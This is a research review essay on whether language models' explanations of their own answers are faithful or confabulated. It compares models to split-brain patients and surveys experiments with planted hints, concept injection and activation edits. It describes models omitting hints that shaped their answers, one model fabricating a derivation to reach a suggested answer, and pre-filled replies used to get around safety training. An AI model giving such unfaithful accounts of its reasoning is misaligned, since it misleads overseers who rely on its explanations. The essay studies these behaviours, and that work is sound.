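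An explanation that omits the expert may still be true. If a model would have chosen X 22% of the time anyway, and chose it about 90% of the time with the sentence about the expert, roughly a quarter of its matching answers didn't need the expert. Similarly, some of the students who named Tide after memorising "ocean" and "moon" would have named it anyway.

Models also had to explain X when they had chosen something else, which made them more like the volunteers in the choice blindness experiments than like P.S. This affects the mention rate for Qwen3-8B, which referred to the expert in 16.7% of its explanations for answers it had not chosen, but in only 3.1% of those where it had followed the expert.

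### Leaving out a cause and not using it

The expert's sentence was still in the text when the model explained its answer, so the situation is more like Maier's experiment, in which few people mentioned the moving cord, than like the shovel trial.

The omission alone doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence. The sentence might, for instance, have led the model to argue more confidently for X. Similarly, in the choice blindness experiments, people's original choice sometimes affected their explanations even when they never mentioned a switch.

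Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the team that traced the addition problem gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to get the 0.8, though a reader would see an ordinary derivation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much influence a hint can have through reasoning that doesn't mention it. They wrote p for the probability that a model gives the hinted answer, and swapped the question and the reasoning separately:

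direct effect = p(hinted question, ordinary reasoning) − p(plain question, ordinary reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, ordinary reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. If it raises p even when the hint is removed from the question, the reasoning carries some of the hint's influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. But the automated judge used to identify mentions of the hint detected only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have named the professor.

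Zaman and Srivastava also asked the same question repeatedly. With the professor's hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. They conclude that many omissions make a model's account incomplete rather than false. Repetition made little difference for small models when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, so this explanation doesn't cover every omission.

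This method doesn't work for an explanation given after the answer, because the explanation comes too late to change it. The test is instead whether the planted cause affects the explanation itself. Eftekharizadeh counts the explanation as having *causal access* to the cue if changing the model's internal record of which option the expert named shifts the explanation in the corresponding direction. The shift must also be larger than that from a similar change that carries no information about the option.

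### Looking for the cue inside the model

Researchers commonly use three kinds of evidence to argue that a model uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh tried all three, each with a control designed to catch its most likely error.

*Attribution* means altering a model's components one at a time to find which ones matter. In an earlier experiment with a different hint, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components accounted for 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a random set of similar components. The same search on the explanation at first gave a slightly lower ratio, 2.42. However, some components matter for writing any fluent text, whatever the hint. Eftekharizadeh therefore tested the result on a separate group of questions, requiring the effect to be at least twice that of the matched random set and at least twice its own spread. The figures were 1.85 and 0.57, so it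 failed both requirements.

*Transplanting* means copying activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that writes the explanation. If the explanation changes, the copied activations might have carried the cue with them. To see how far it changed, Eftekharizadeh measured the probabilities of the explanation's first word on a scale where 1 is the change caused by rewriting the expert's sentence to name another option. The transplant scored 0.194, which looks substantial. But a transplant from a run where the expert had named a different option scored 0.189. The effect can be split into two parts:

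general effect = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19

cue-specific effect = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Inserting foreign activations produced almost all the effect, regardless of which option the expert had named. The main cause was a position mismatch that put activations from the expert's sentence onto other words. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two transplants was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Eftekharizadeh therefore found no cue-specific effect but could not exclude a small one. The attribution and transplant tests covered only Qwen3-1.7B's explanations and used questions set aside for developing the methods.

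*Recovering* the cue means predicting from the activations which option the expert named. On new questions, these predictions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation that the choice of option caused. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) got a similar result in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using reasoning that never mentioned a hint. In two of their three models, they could recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time. They could often do so even when the model had not followed the hint, which shows that a model's activations can contain information about a hint that does not determine its answer.

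To test whether the explanation used the record, Eftekharizadeh found the direction in the activations that distinguished one named option from another. One test erased the activations' component along that direction, and the other replaced it with the component from a run in which the expert had named a different option. If the explanation depended on the record, each edit should have changed the explanation.

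Both tests had two controls. One was a random direction with the typical shape of the model's activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels showing which option the expert had named, then fitted a direction by the same procedure. This direction could reflect whatever the expert's sentences have in common, or quirks of the fitting, but not the identity of the option. To pass, the real direction needed a reliable effect, and the controls had to produce clearly less than half that effect.

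Three models failed in different ways:

- Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect.
- Qwen3-8B had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of rewriting the sentence.
- Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, 0.28%. It was larger than the random control's in every repetition, but the scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

If Eftekharizadeh had used only the random control, the result for Llama-3.2-3B would have looked like evidence of causal access. The scrambled-label control isn't a perfect match, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. But it does show that much of the effect could arise without any information about which option the expert had named.

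Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments neither established causal access nor ruled it out. The edits changed the activations at one position in one layer, mostly along a single direction. The explanation might depend on the cue in a different layer, or in a form that these edits don't disturb. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read. In these models that was the second or third layer, near the original words, and later computation doesn't necessarily use the cue there.

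Rewriting the sentence slightly changed the probabilities of the explanation's first word, although the answer under discussion stayed the same. The text of the hint therefore has some effect on the explanation, whereas P.S.'s speaking hemisphere was completely cut off from the picture of snow. But this doesn't show that the explanation uses the information that drove the answer, since the probabilities might have changed only because the expert now disagrees with X.

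### One model that partly passed

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three, met the criterion on one of the two tests. Replacing the cue's value changed the probabilities for the explanation's first word by 0.047% as much as rewriting the sentence did. The change was reliably larger than with either control in all three repetitions, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of it. Erasing the cue had no reliable effect.

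Two other explanations for the pass remain. First, replacing the value along the cue's direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did, and about twelve times as much as the random one. A larger change might move the explanation further whatever information it carries. Second, the replacement value came from a run where the expert disagreed with X, so an effect could come from the disagreement, not from the identity of the option. This problem also affects the rewritten sentence. Eftekharizadeh reported the result as a pass, along with both problems, and did not change the criterion afterwards.

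Even without these problems, the effect was far too small to suggest that the explanation relies on the cue. The edits also rarely changed what the models wrote. In one repetition of the test on Qwen3-1.7B, the text was unchanged in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons.

The four models are small, with one to eight billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. The internal effects did not rise or fall steadily with size, so they give no basis for predicting what a much larger model would do. The four models also answered without writing out their reasoning, as larger models often do, and writing it out seems to make models more likely to acknowledge a hint. A model that names the expert in its reasoning and can reread that reasoning when it explains itself could give the true cause without any access to the computation that produced the answer.

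## Whether language models have any access to their own internal states

Experiments with planted hints could not settle whether models have access to the causes of their answers. Other researchers have tested access more directly, some by comparing a model's account of itself with an outsider's account of it, and others by altering the model's activations and checking whether its account changes to match. They have found that what models write about their internal states has some connection to those states, but the connection is unreliable and the accounts seem to contain little detail.

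### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between self-reports and observers' guesses to language models. They trained a model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character, without writing the replies. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. Since both had the same outside evidence, the first should do better only if it has some other source of information about itself. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time.

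The other source may simply be that a model works out its reply internally and then reads off the second character, much as a person can say what they would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu. Imagining the menu tells them what they would choose but not why. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's opinion would sway their answers, which is the task most like the planted hints.

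Llama may have had an unfair advantage too. A model that guesses how "a model" would reply will tend to be most accurate about itself, because its own replies are closer to its guesses than any other model's are. A fairer test would use a nearly identical model as the observer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

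They showed each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities the model gives to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2". If a model uses its own knowledge of grammar when it answers, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a twin's. They did not, and a second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. The models did well on grammar by both measures, but the measures agreed only weakly, so a model may use somewhat different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than it uses to write.

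Studies from 2026 disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder's comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on examples to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other's. Training helped a great deal, but neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, the other models all came from different model families, so a closely related model might have explained the behaviour equally well.

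Similarity between models can't explain all the differences, because Qwen and Llama come from different companies and still predicted each other well. The task may matter more, since a model can work out a single reply internally but can't do the same for general claims about how it behaves.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues later asked models to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'. A wild sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a model could infer its temperature from its own text, and the inference account says people explain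 themselves in the same way.

These experiments can only provide evidence on whether a model has any access to its own internal states. They can't test whether restoring access to information makes an explanation accurate, because none of them changes what information reaches the model.

### Inserting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a model's internal state directly. Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. P.S.'s chicken-shed story would fail the dependence requirement, because he would have told the same story whatever had sent his left hand to the shovel. Lindsey adds that the model should register the state in some way before putting it into words, but says that the experiments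 give only indirect evidence of this.

Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern, at a chosen strength, to one layer's activations while the model answered a question. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers can insert "thoughts" in this way and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

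A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently and said it detected an inserted concept before correctly naming it. The order matters because inserting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it. A model that had already written about bread, for example, could notice something odd by rereading its own text, as any observer could. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, compared its current state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself.

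Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect a thought. Inserting concepts did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the result is not just a general bias towards yes. The model might also have said yes to get a chance to talk about the concept, so Lindsey told it that it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of insertions.

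Even successful reports include extra detail that the model may have invented. When Lindsey inserted "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept correctly but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name can be checked. Some failures resemble models' failure to mention planted hints. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model said that it detected no thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

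### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Detection depended heavily on the layer.

| | Said they detected an insertion | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

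When Qwen detected an insertion but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses were not related to the right answer, as they should have been if it had partial information about the concept. They also came early, about 12 words into the reply, while right ones could take about 43. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the insertion at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less at the later layers. They conclude that the model detects something unusual, but names the right concept only because the continuing insertion pushes its words toward it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which the signal is real but the account of its content is made up. The upset split-brain patient who blamed the experimenter may also have sensed something real and made up the explanation.

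Even a model's claim to have detected an inserted thought should be interpreted with care. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests that the insertion was only making it say yes to such questions. Lederman and Mahowald found the effect convincing only at the other layers. At one of those layers, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

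*Can LLMs Introspect?* added a condition that Lindsey's design lacked, leaving the activations alone and stating in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test also reported an inserted thought in this condition. When the models could also choose a third answer, "the prompt was manipulated", Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models therefore seem to react to anything irregular, wherever it comes from. The paper points out that a simple rule could detect insertions without any self-examination, by printing a warning whenever the activations grew too large.

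This is a fair objection to the word "introspection", but such a rule would still connect the internal state to the report. Even an alarm with no information about its cause would give a model a little access to its own processing.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traces how such an alarm works in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, one group of features pushes the model towards answering "no". Earlier features that respond to unusual activations can suppress that group, allowing the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on different, later layers. The alarm came with the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

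This later training also seems to hide some detections. It teaches models to deny thoughts or inner states as well as to refuse harmful requests. When the team removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A model's report that it detects nothing can therefore be partly a learned habit, whereas split-brain patients who said they saw nothing on the left did lack the information.

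Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a situation closer to that of someone explaining an earlier action. They inserted a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation, then asked the model whether a concept had been inserted. Any evidence of the insertion had to come from the earlier activations. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an insertion and 0.2% without one. When they also gave the model a text explaining how it might access its earlier states, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. The text did not change the model's weights, so the model was already able to use its earlier states.

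But when they described the insertion more vaguely, meaningless filler of the same length as the explanatory text worked best, and in Llama-3.3-70B the explanatory text made detection worse. Falsely telling the model that they had retrained it worked about as well as telling it the truth, which suggests that it can't identify what kind of change they made.

Unlike Lederman and Mahowald, they found some information about which concept had been inserted. Given a list of nine concepts, the model's late layers almost always pointed to the inserted one when it was "programming", and usually when it was "death" or "truth", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that inserting a concept can leave a lasting pull towards it without the model recognising the insertion.

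### Disowning a word

People can write part of a chatbot's reply for it, and some do this to get around its safety training. Anthropic trains Claude to resist this, so Claude models are fairly good at spotting words that are out of character. Lindsey inserted such words into replies in an experiment that resembles choice blindness, in which people defend choosing a photograph they had rejected.

Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, asked what word came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intentional. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, inserting the matching concept reduced apologies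 for the planted word more than inserting an unrelated one. Inserting the matching concept after the planted answer did not have a similar effect. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the insertion had not simply overwritten it.

Most participants in the choice blindness experiments accepted the switched photograph. Claude usually rejected the switched word, but accepted it when Lindsey had also changed the earlier record to match. The equivalent change in the human experiments would be to alter participants' memory of the face they chose as well as the photograph. The comparison favours Claude, because the two faces were similar, while "bread" is a very strange response to a painting. A word such as "frame" would make the comparison fairer.

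After accepting the word, Claude made up a reason for it, as people did for the wrong photograph. In the bread example, the reason was so bizarre that the model backed away from it. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, an essay on an online forum, interprets this as a mixture of real access and confabulation. On this reading, Claude consulted an earlier state to decide whether it had meant the word, but had no such state to explain why, much as people can know they wanted something and be wrong about the reason.

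The first half of this reading is uncertain. The inserted pattern may only have made "bread" seem related to the sentence, leading the model to judge that the word fitted. That would still show that the model's answer depended on earlier activations, but these would reflect how it had interpreted the sentence rather than record what it intended to say. Lindsey accepts that the model might use information from any stage between the raw text and a finished intention.

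The experiment reverses the test of restored access. Lindsey supplied false information about an earlier state, and Claude's account became false in the corresponding way. So some of what Claude says about its past replies depends on what was happening inside it.

### Training models to explain themselves

If a connection exists but models use it badly, training might improve it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three kinds of question whose answers they could check:

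- what kind of text makes a given pattern in the activations strong;
- how the output would change if they replaced some activations;
- how the output would change if they removed part of the input, such as a hint.

For the first kind, they gave the activation pattern itself to the explainer, the model that had to describe it, by inserting the pattern where a word would normally go. They trained several explainers to describe patterns from Llama-3.1-8B. The first score below is how closely a description matched a reference description. The second is how well the description predicted where the activation would be strong, on new patterns of a different type. Both are out of 100.

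| Explainer | Match to reference | Prediction on new patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues describe this as privileged access because the model generally explained itself better than other models did, even larger ones. But its predecessor explained it just as well. All the explainers were also given the activation, which an outside observer wouldn't have. Llama's advantage was that it could interpret the activation, probably because it stores information in the same form. A close relative that uses much the same form could interpret it too. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, "itself" is also a loose term here, because training changes the explainer but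 not the model it describes.

This directly tests restoring access, because the researchers gave the explainer the information it was missing. On the first score, the information alone was not enough. The untrained model received the same patterns but described them much less accurately, so the model also had to learn to put them into words. A human equivalent would be a patient whose speech area receives the right hemisphere's signals in a form it has never learned to use.

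Li and colleagues again found an advantage for the model itself on questions about removing a hint. Binder's team had found none on similar questions, and *Would this change your answer?* found none on its own. It is still unclear whether models have any special insight into what influences their answers.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, handed over no activations. They taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary shoppers, each with a random set of preferences. One might be Macbeth choosing a flat, for example, with a weight between −100 and +100 on each of five attributes such as size and ceiling height. The right choice was the option with the higher total:

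score of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is the shopper's weight on it. The models saw 50 choices per shopper but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights.

As mentioned in the discussion of Haiku's addition, the stated weights correlated moderately well with the actual ones, and better after further training. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. The original versions of the models, which had not learned the preferences, could barely guess them (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The models also could not have inferred the weights from choices, because none were in view.

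This shows that models can describe something they learned only from examples, which Haiku did not do with addition, but they may not have observed themselves choosing. In learning the choices, they may also have stored a description of the shopper, just as anyone reading about Macbeth's purchases would learn his taste. An outsider who had studied the same 5,000 choices could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did, so testing for introspection here would require the comparison that Binder's team made. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected.

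### Turning activations into sentences

In 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into English. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and then rebuild the input from it. Here the code is a short passage of text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

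The researchers make two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word and writes four or five short fragments about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those fragments and tries to rebuild the activation. The closer it gets, the greater the verbaliser's reward. The researchers score the pair by comparing its error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

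fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of guessing the average)

The score for three Claude models was about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Because this reward doesn't require readable English, the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward checks the wrong thing, because a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation without being true of it, just as a shelf mark lets a librarian find a book without describing its contents. For example, a verbaliser might write that a model believes someone is testing it. Anthropic's researchers confirmed that such descriptions vary as expected between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only that the prompt looks artificial would vary in the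 same way.

Some of the evidence goes beyond rebuilding activations. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's text included an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt activations from both versions of the text and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, according to the text, a model was repeating an earlier answer and ignoring a tool's result, and separate tracing of the model confirmed this. Šekrst and Geld accept that such states affect what the model does, but question whether the text correctly identifies the kind of state, for instance whether it is a belief or just a representation of the instructions.

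The verbaliser receives the activation as input, so a cut connection can't explain a false account. Restoring access is therefore not enough to produce a true explanation if nothing rewards the speaker for telling the truth. Researchers could test this on the sum of 36 and 59. A verbaliser applied to Haiku's activations as it answers might describe the two paths that the tracing found, or it might mention carrying the 1.

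## Arguments for and against calling a language model's self-explanation an interpreter

The comparison between language models and split-brain patients is easiest to judge as an argument with four premises:

1. One process produces the model's answer.
2. Another process produces its explanation.
3. The process that explains has no access to the process that answered.
4. It fills the gap with a plausible story.

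If all four are true, a model's self-explanation resembles P.S.'s story about the chicken shed, and "interpreter" is a fair name for whatever writes it.

### Whether there are two processes

Sometimes a language model has no earlier process to explain. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly. Its later answers varied across all ten. It had not chosen anything, because every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the text, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. If someone asked the model why it had picked number 8 in the original game, it would give a reason for a choice it had never made, whereas P.S. was asked about a movement his hand had already made.

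When a language model explains an earlier answer, the explanation comes from a later forward pass. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) stresses that this is another run of the same program, so the explanation has no more authority than any other output. But a later run is not a separate system, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. The two runs are more like one person acting and later explaining the action than like two hemispheres.

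Choosing and reporting on those choices could still depend on different parts of the network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* tests this by repeating the imaginary-shopper experiment on the open model Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports only weakly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, that second correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

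The researchers then made 32 pairs of models. They trained both models in each pair on the same new shopper, but only one reported the shopper's preferences accurately. In the inaccurate models, what they had learned about the shopper mattered most at layer 49 when they chose and at layer 38 when they reported. In the accurate models, it mattered most at layer 38 for both. So choosing and explaining can be largely separate in one model and overlap in another that makes much the same choices.

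### Whether the explanation can use what produced the answer

A language model's structure limits how later tokens can use earlier computation, though nothing in it corresponds to the surgeon's cut. Attention in a given layer can use earlier tokens only in the form they had on entering that layer. If a model computes something in layer 49, layer 38 can't use it at a later token unless it affected the words the model wrote.

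A limit of this kind may explain the inaccurate reports. The researchers suspect that a model can state a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for its existing machinery to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate than when they trained every layer. This is the closest analogue in a language model to repairing a split-brain patient's disconnection. However, the model made its reports and its choices in separate conversations, so it was using preferences stored in its weights and had no access to any particular choice.

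Sarkar's argument for a lack of access is that an explanation can't reflect information about how the model produced an answer if that information is not available when the model writes the explanation. This is true, but the "bread" experiment suggests that some of this information is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The claim that explanations never have access is therefore too strong. Researchers have to test case by case whether a particular explanation used information about how the model produced the answer.

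*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a higher standard for calling this access introspection. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal states to do so, but nobody would say that it is examining them. To introspect in the strong sense, it would have to represent those states as its own. Some computer programs do something similar when they not only use the values in their memory but also obtain a description of them. No experiment so far shows this in a language model. But the interpreter argument holds only if the explaining process receives no information from the answering process. A model could fail the test for introspection and still be much better informed than P.S.'s left hemisphere.

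### Interpreter, writer or reader

A language model could produce a plausible explanation of its own behavior in at least three ways. It could infer a reason from the conversation, including its own output, as an outside reader would. It could repeat the way people usually explain such behavior, regardless of what it did itself. Or it could base its explanation partly on the activations that led to its answer. Gazzaniga's term "interpreter" fits only the first well, because the split-brain patient P.S. built his story from what his left hemisphere could see.

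Two experiments could distinguish the two possibilities. In the first, a model writes out 36 + 59 in an unusual way, as 36 + 60 − 1, and then explains how it got 95. In the second, researchers keep every word of a conversation the same but change the model's activations so that it reaches 95 by another route.

| | Unusual written working | Different internal route, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Describes the unusual working | Gives the same explanation as before |
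| Writer | Describes carrying the 1 | Gives the same explanation as before |
| Reader | Describes the working if the answer depended on it | Changes its explanation to match |

As in Eftekharizadeh's tests, a change in the explanation counts only if it goes in the right direction.

Existing results include likely examples of a writer, a reader and an interpreter. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 looks like that of a writer, while Claude's answers about "bread" suggest a reader. A model that judges its own temperature seems to be an interpreter, because it does no better than an outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) contrasts this with hunger, which a person can feel without watching their own behaviour.

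Lindsey points out that models' training text contains many examples of people introspecting, so they can imitate introspection whether or not they are capable of it. This might explain why they write standard explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt guided them with rationales, their edits were closer to the evidence that people had picked out, but less likely to change the decision, and so less accurate as explanations of the model.

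One reply can also mix the three, as Opus 4.1's report about "constellations" probably did. Human reports may be mixed too. Šekrst and Geld describe a version of the choice blindness experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) recorded participants' brain activity. Participants' reports depended on both internal evidence about their decision and the feedback they received, and misleading feedback influenced the reports more when the internal evidence was weak.

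A language model may use more than one system to read its own internal states. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude's judgement of whether it had meant to write a word was most sensitive to changes in one layer, while two other abilities were most sensitive to changes in a later layer. If several mechanisms each supply part of an explanation, calling them "the interpreter" will be misleading.

### How firmly researchers make the comparison

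Sarkar does not mention split-brain patients, but would probably find the comparison too generous to language models. Sarkar thinks even "justification" and "rationalisation" imply too much reflection, because a model only produces text that looks like a justification. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

By Sarkar's standard, a real explanation of an output would have to refer to things such as the training data, the weights or the activations. Few human explanations meet an equivalent standard, and Sarkar accepts that people explain themselves successfully without mentioning neurons. Similarly, "I chose B because the expert recommended it" could be a true and useful explanation of a model's answer without describing its activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a looser standard, which counts an explanation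 as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related questions. But an interpreter that guessed well would also pass, so this standard measures an explanation's usefulness more than the model's access to what caused its answer.

Barez and colleagues cite Gazzaniga, but they make the comparison only in an appendix and call it speculative. They suggest that brains and language models both do many things in parallel, while speech presents one step at a time. Any spoken account must therefore leave a lot out. This is a weaker claim than saying that the speaker lacks access to the process, since a historian with every relevant document also has to leave most of them out. It suggests that explanations will be incomplete, but does not explain why Haiku described a step that the tracing did not find.

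They also reject the argument that nobody should expect better from models because people confabulate too. Training can teach a model to hide what drives its answers. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations at will, but they can't do the same with people's thoughts. Both are reasons to hold models to a higher standard than people, even if the comparison is accurate.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, builds much more on the comparison. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the brain produces many partial drafts of what is happening, with no single true inner account, and that the self is a kind of fiction at the centre of the resulting stories. Šekrst treats Gazzaniga's patients as the main evidence for this view. On such narrative theories, conscious experience depends partly on a narrator that has no access to its own workings. Models whose written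 reasoning omits a hint they used seem to have this limitation, so training them to give faithful accounts would remove a feature that these theories tie to conscious experience. Šekrst does not claim that models are conscious, and the argument applies only if one takes narrative theories seriously.

Šekrst says that nothing in a model reads its internal computation in order to write its reasoning. The evidence does not establish this, because the tracing of Haiku covered how it produced its answer, not how it produced its explanation. In reply to the objection that models have some introspective access, Šekrst argues that a model still resembles Gazzaniga's interpreter if that access is unreliable, and that if the access becomes reliable, the model is monitoring itself and no longer narrating.

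A model can have unreliable access to its own internal states without behaving like an interpreter. Opus 4.1 missed most of the concepts inserted into its activations, but it never reported one when none had been inserted. Gazzaniga's interpreter should make the opposite mistake and find something to explain when nothing is there.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) suggests that models may show a structural analogue of confabulation. In one experiment, a model suggested changes to make programs run faster and hypothesized why each would work. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurements supported only 41% of the hypotheses. In one case, the model said a change would reduce how often the processor had to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the number of fetches stayed the same. When the model tuned the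 training of neural networks instead, 60% of its changes helped and 90% of its hypotheses were right.

Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions are not based on its explanations, but this doesn't follow from the numbers. Like Bortolotti's shopper Sylvia, the model could have been wrong about the facts and still have acted on its hypothesis. To show that it didn't act on the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to replace the hypothesis and see whether the suggestion stayed the same. Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can show only that success and correct explanation do not always occur together, not how often this happens.

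### What the word "confabulation" implies

People who confabulate believe what they say, so applying the word "confabulation" literally to a language model implies that the model has beliefs. Some researchers accept this. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) describes prompts that refer to a section that does not exist. It suggests that models "may honestly believe" in the section, and compares this to provoked confabulation in patients. But a model could go along with a false instruction without believing it.

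Others prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because they think it implies less. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that the word does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences. Some critics still worry that it makes models sound too human.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines confabulation without requiring belief. A false output is a confabulation if the model gives it no matter what researchers change when they run it, for example because the necessary information was missing from its training. In a *semantic illusion*, by contrast, the information is present but goes unused. For example, people who know that Noah built the ark often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

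On this definition, many explanations that omit a planted hint may not be confabulations, because the hint was still in the prompt. If asking the models another way would get them to mention it, the omission is more like the Moses illusion, in which people say how many animals Moses took on the ark without noticing the mistake, even though they know it was Noah.

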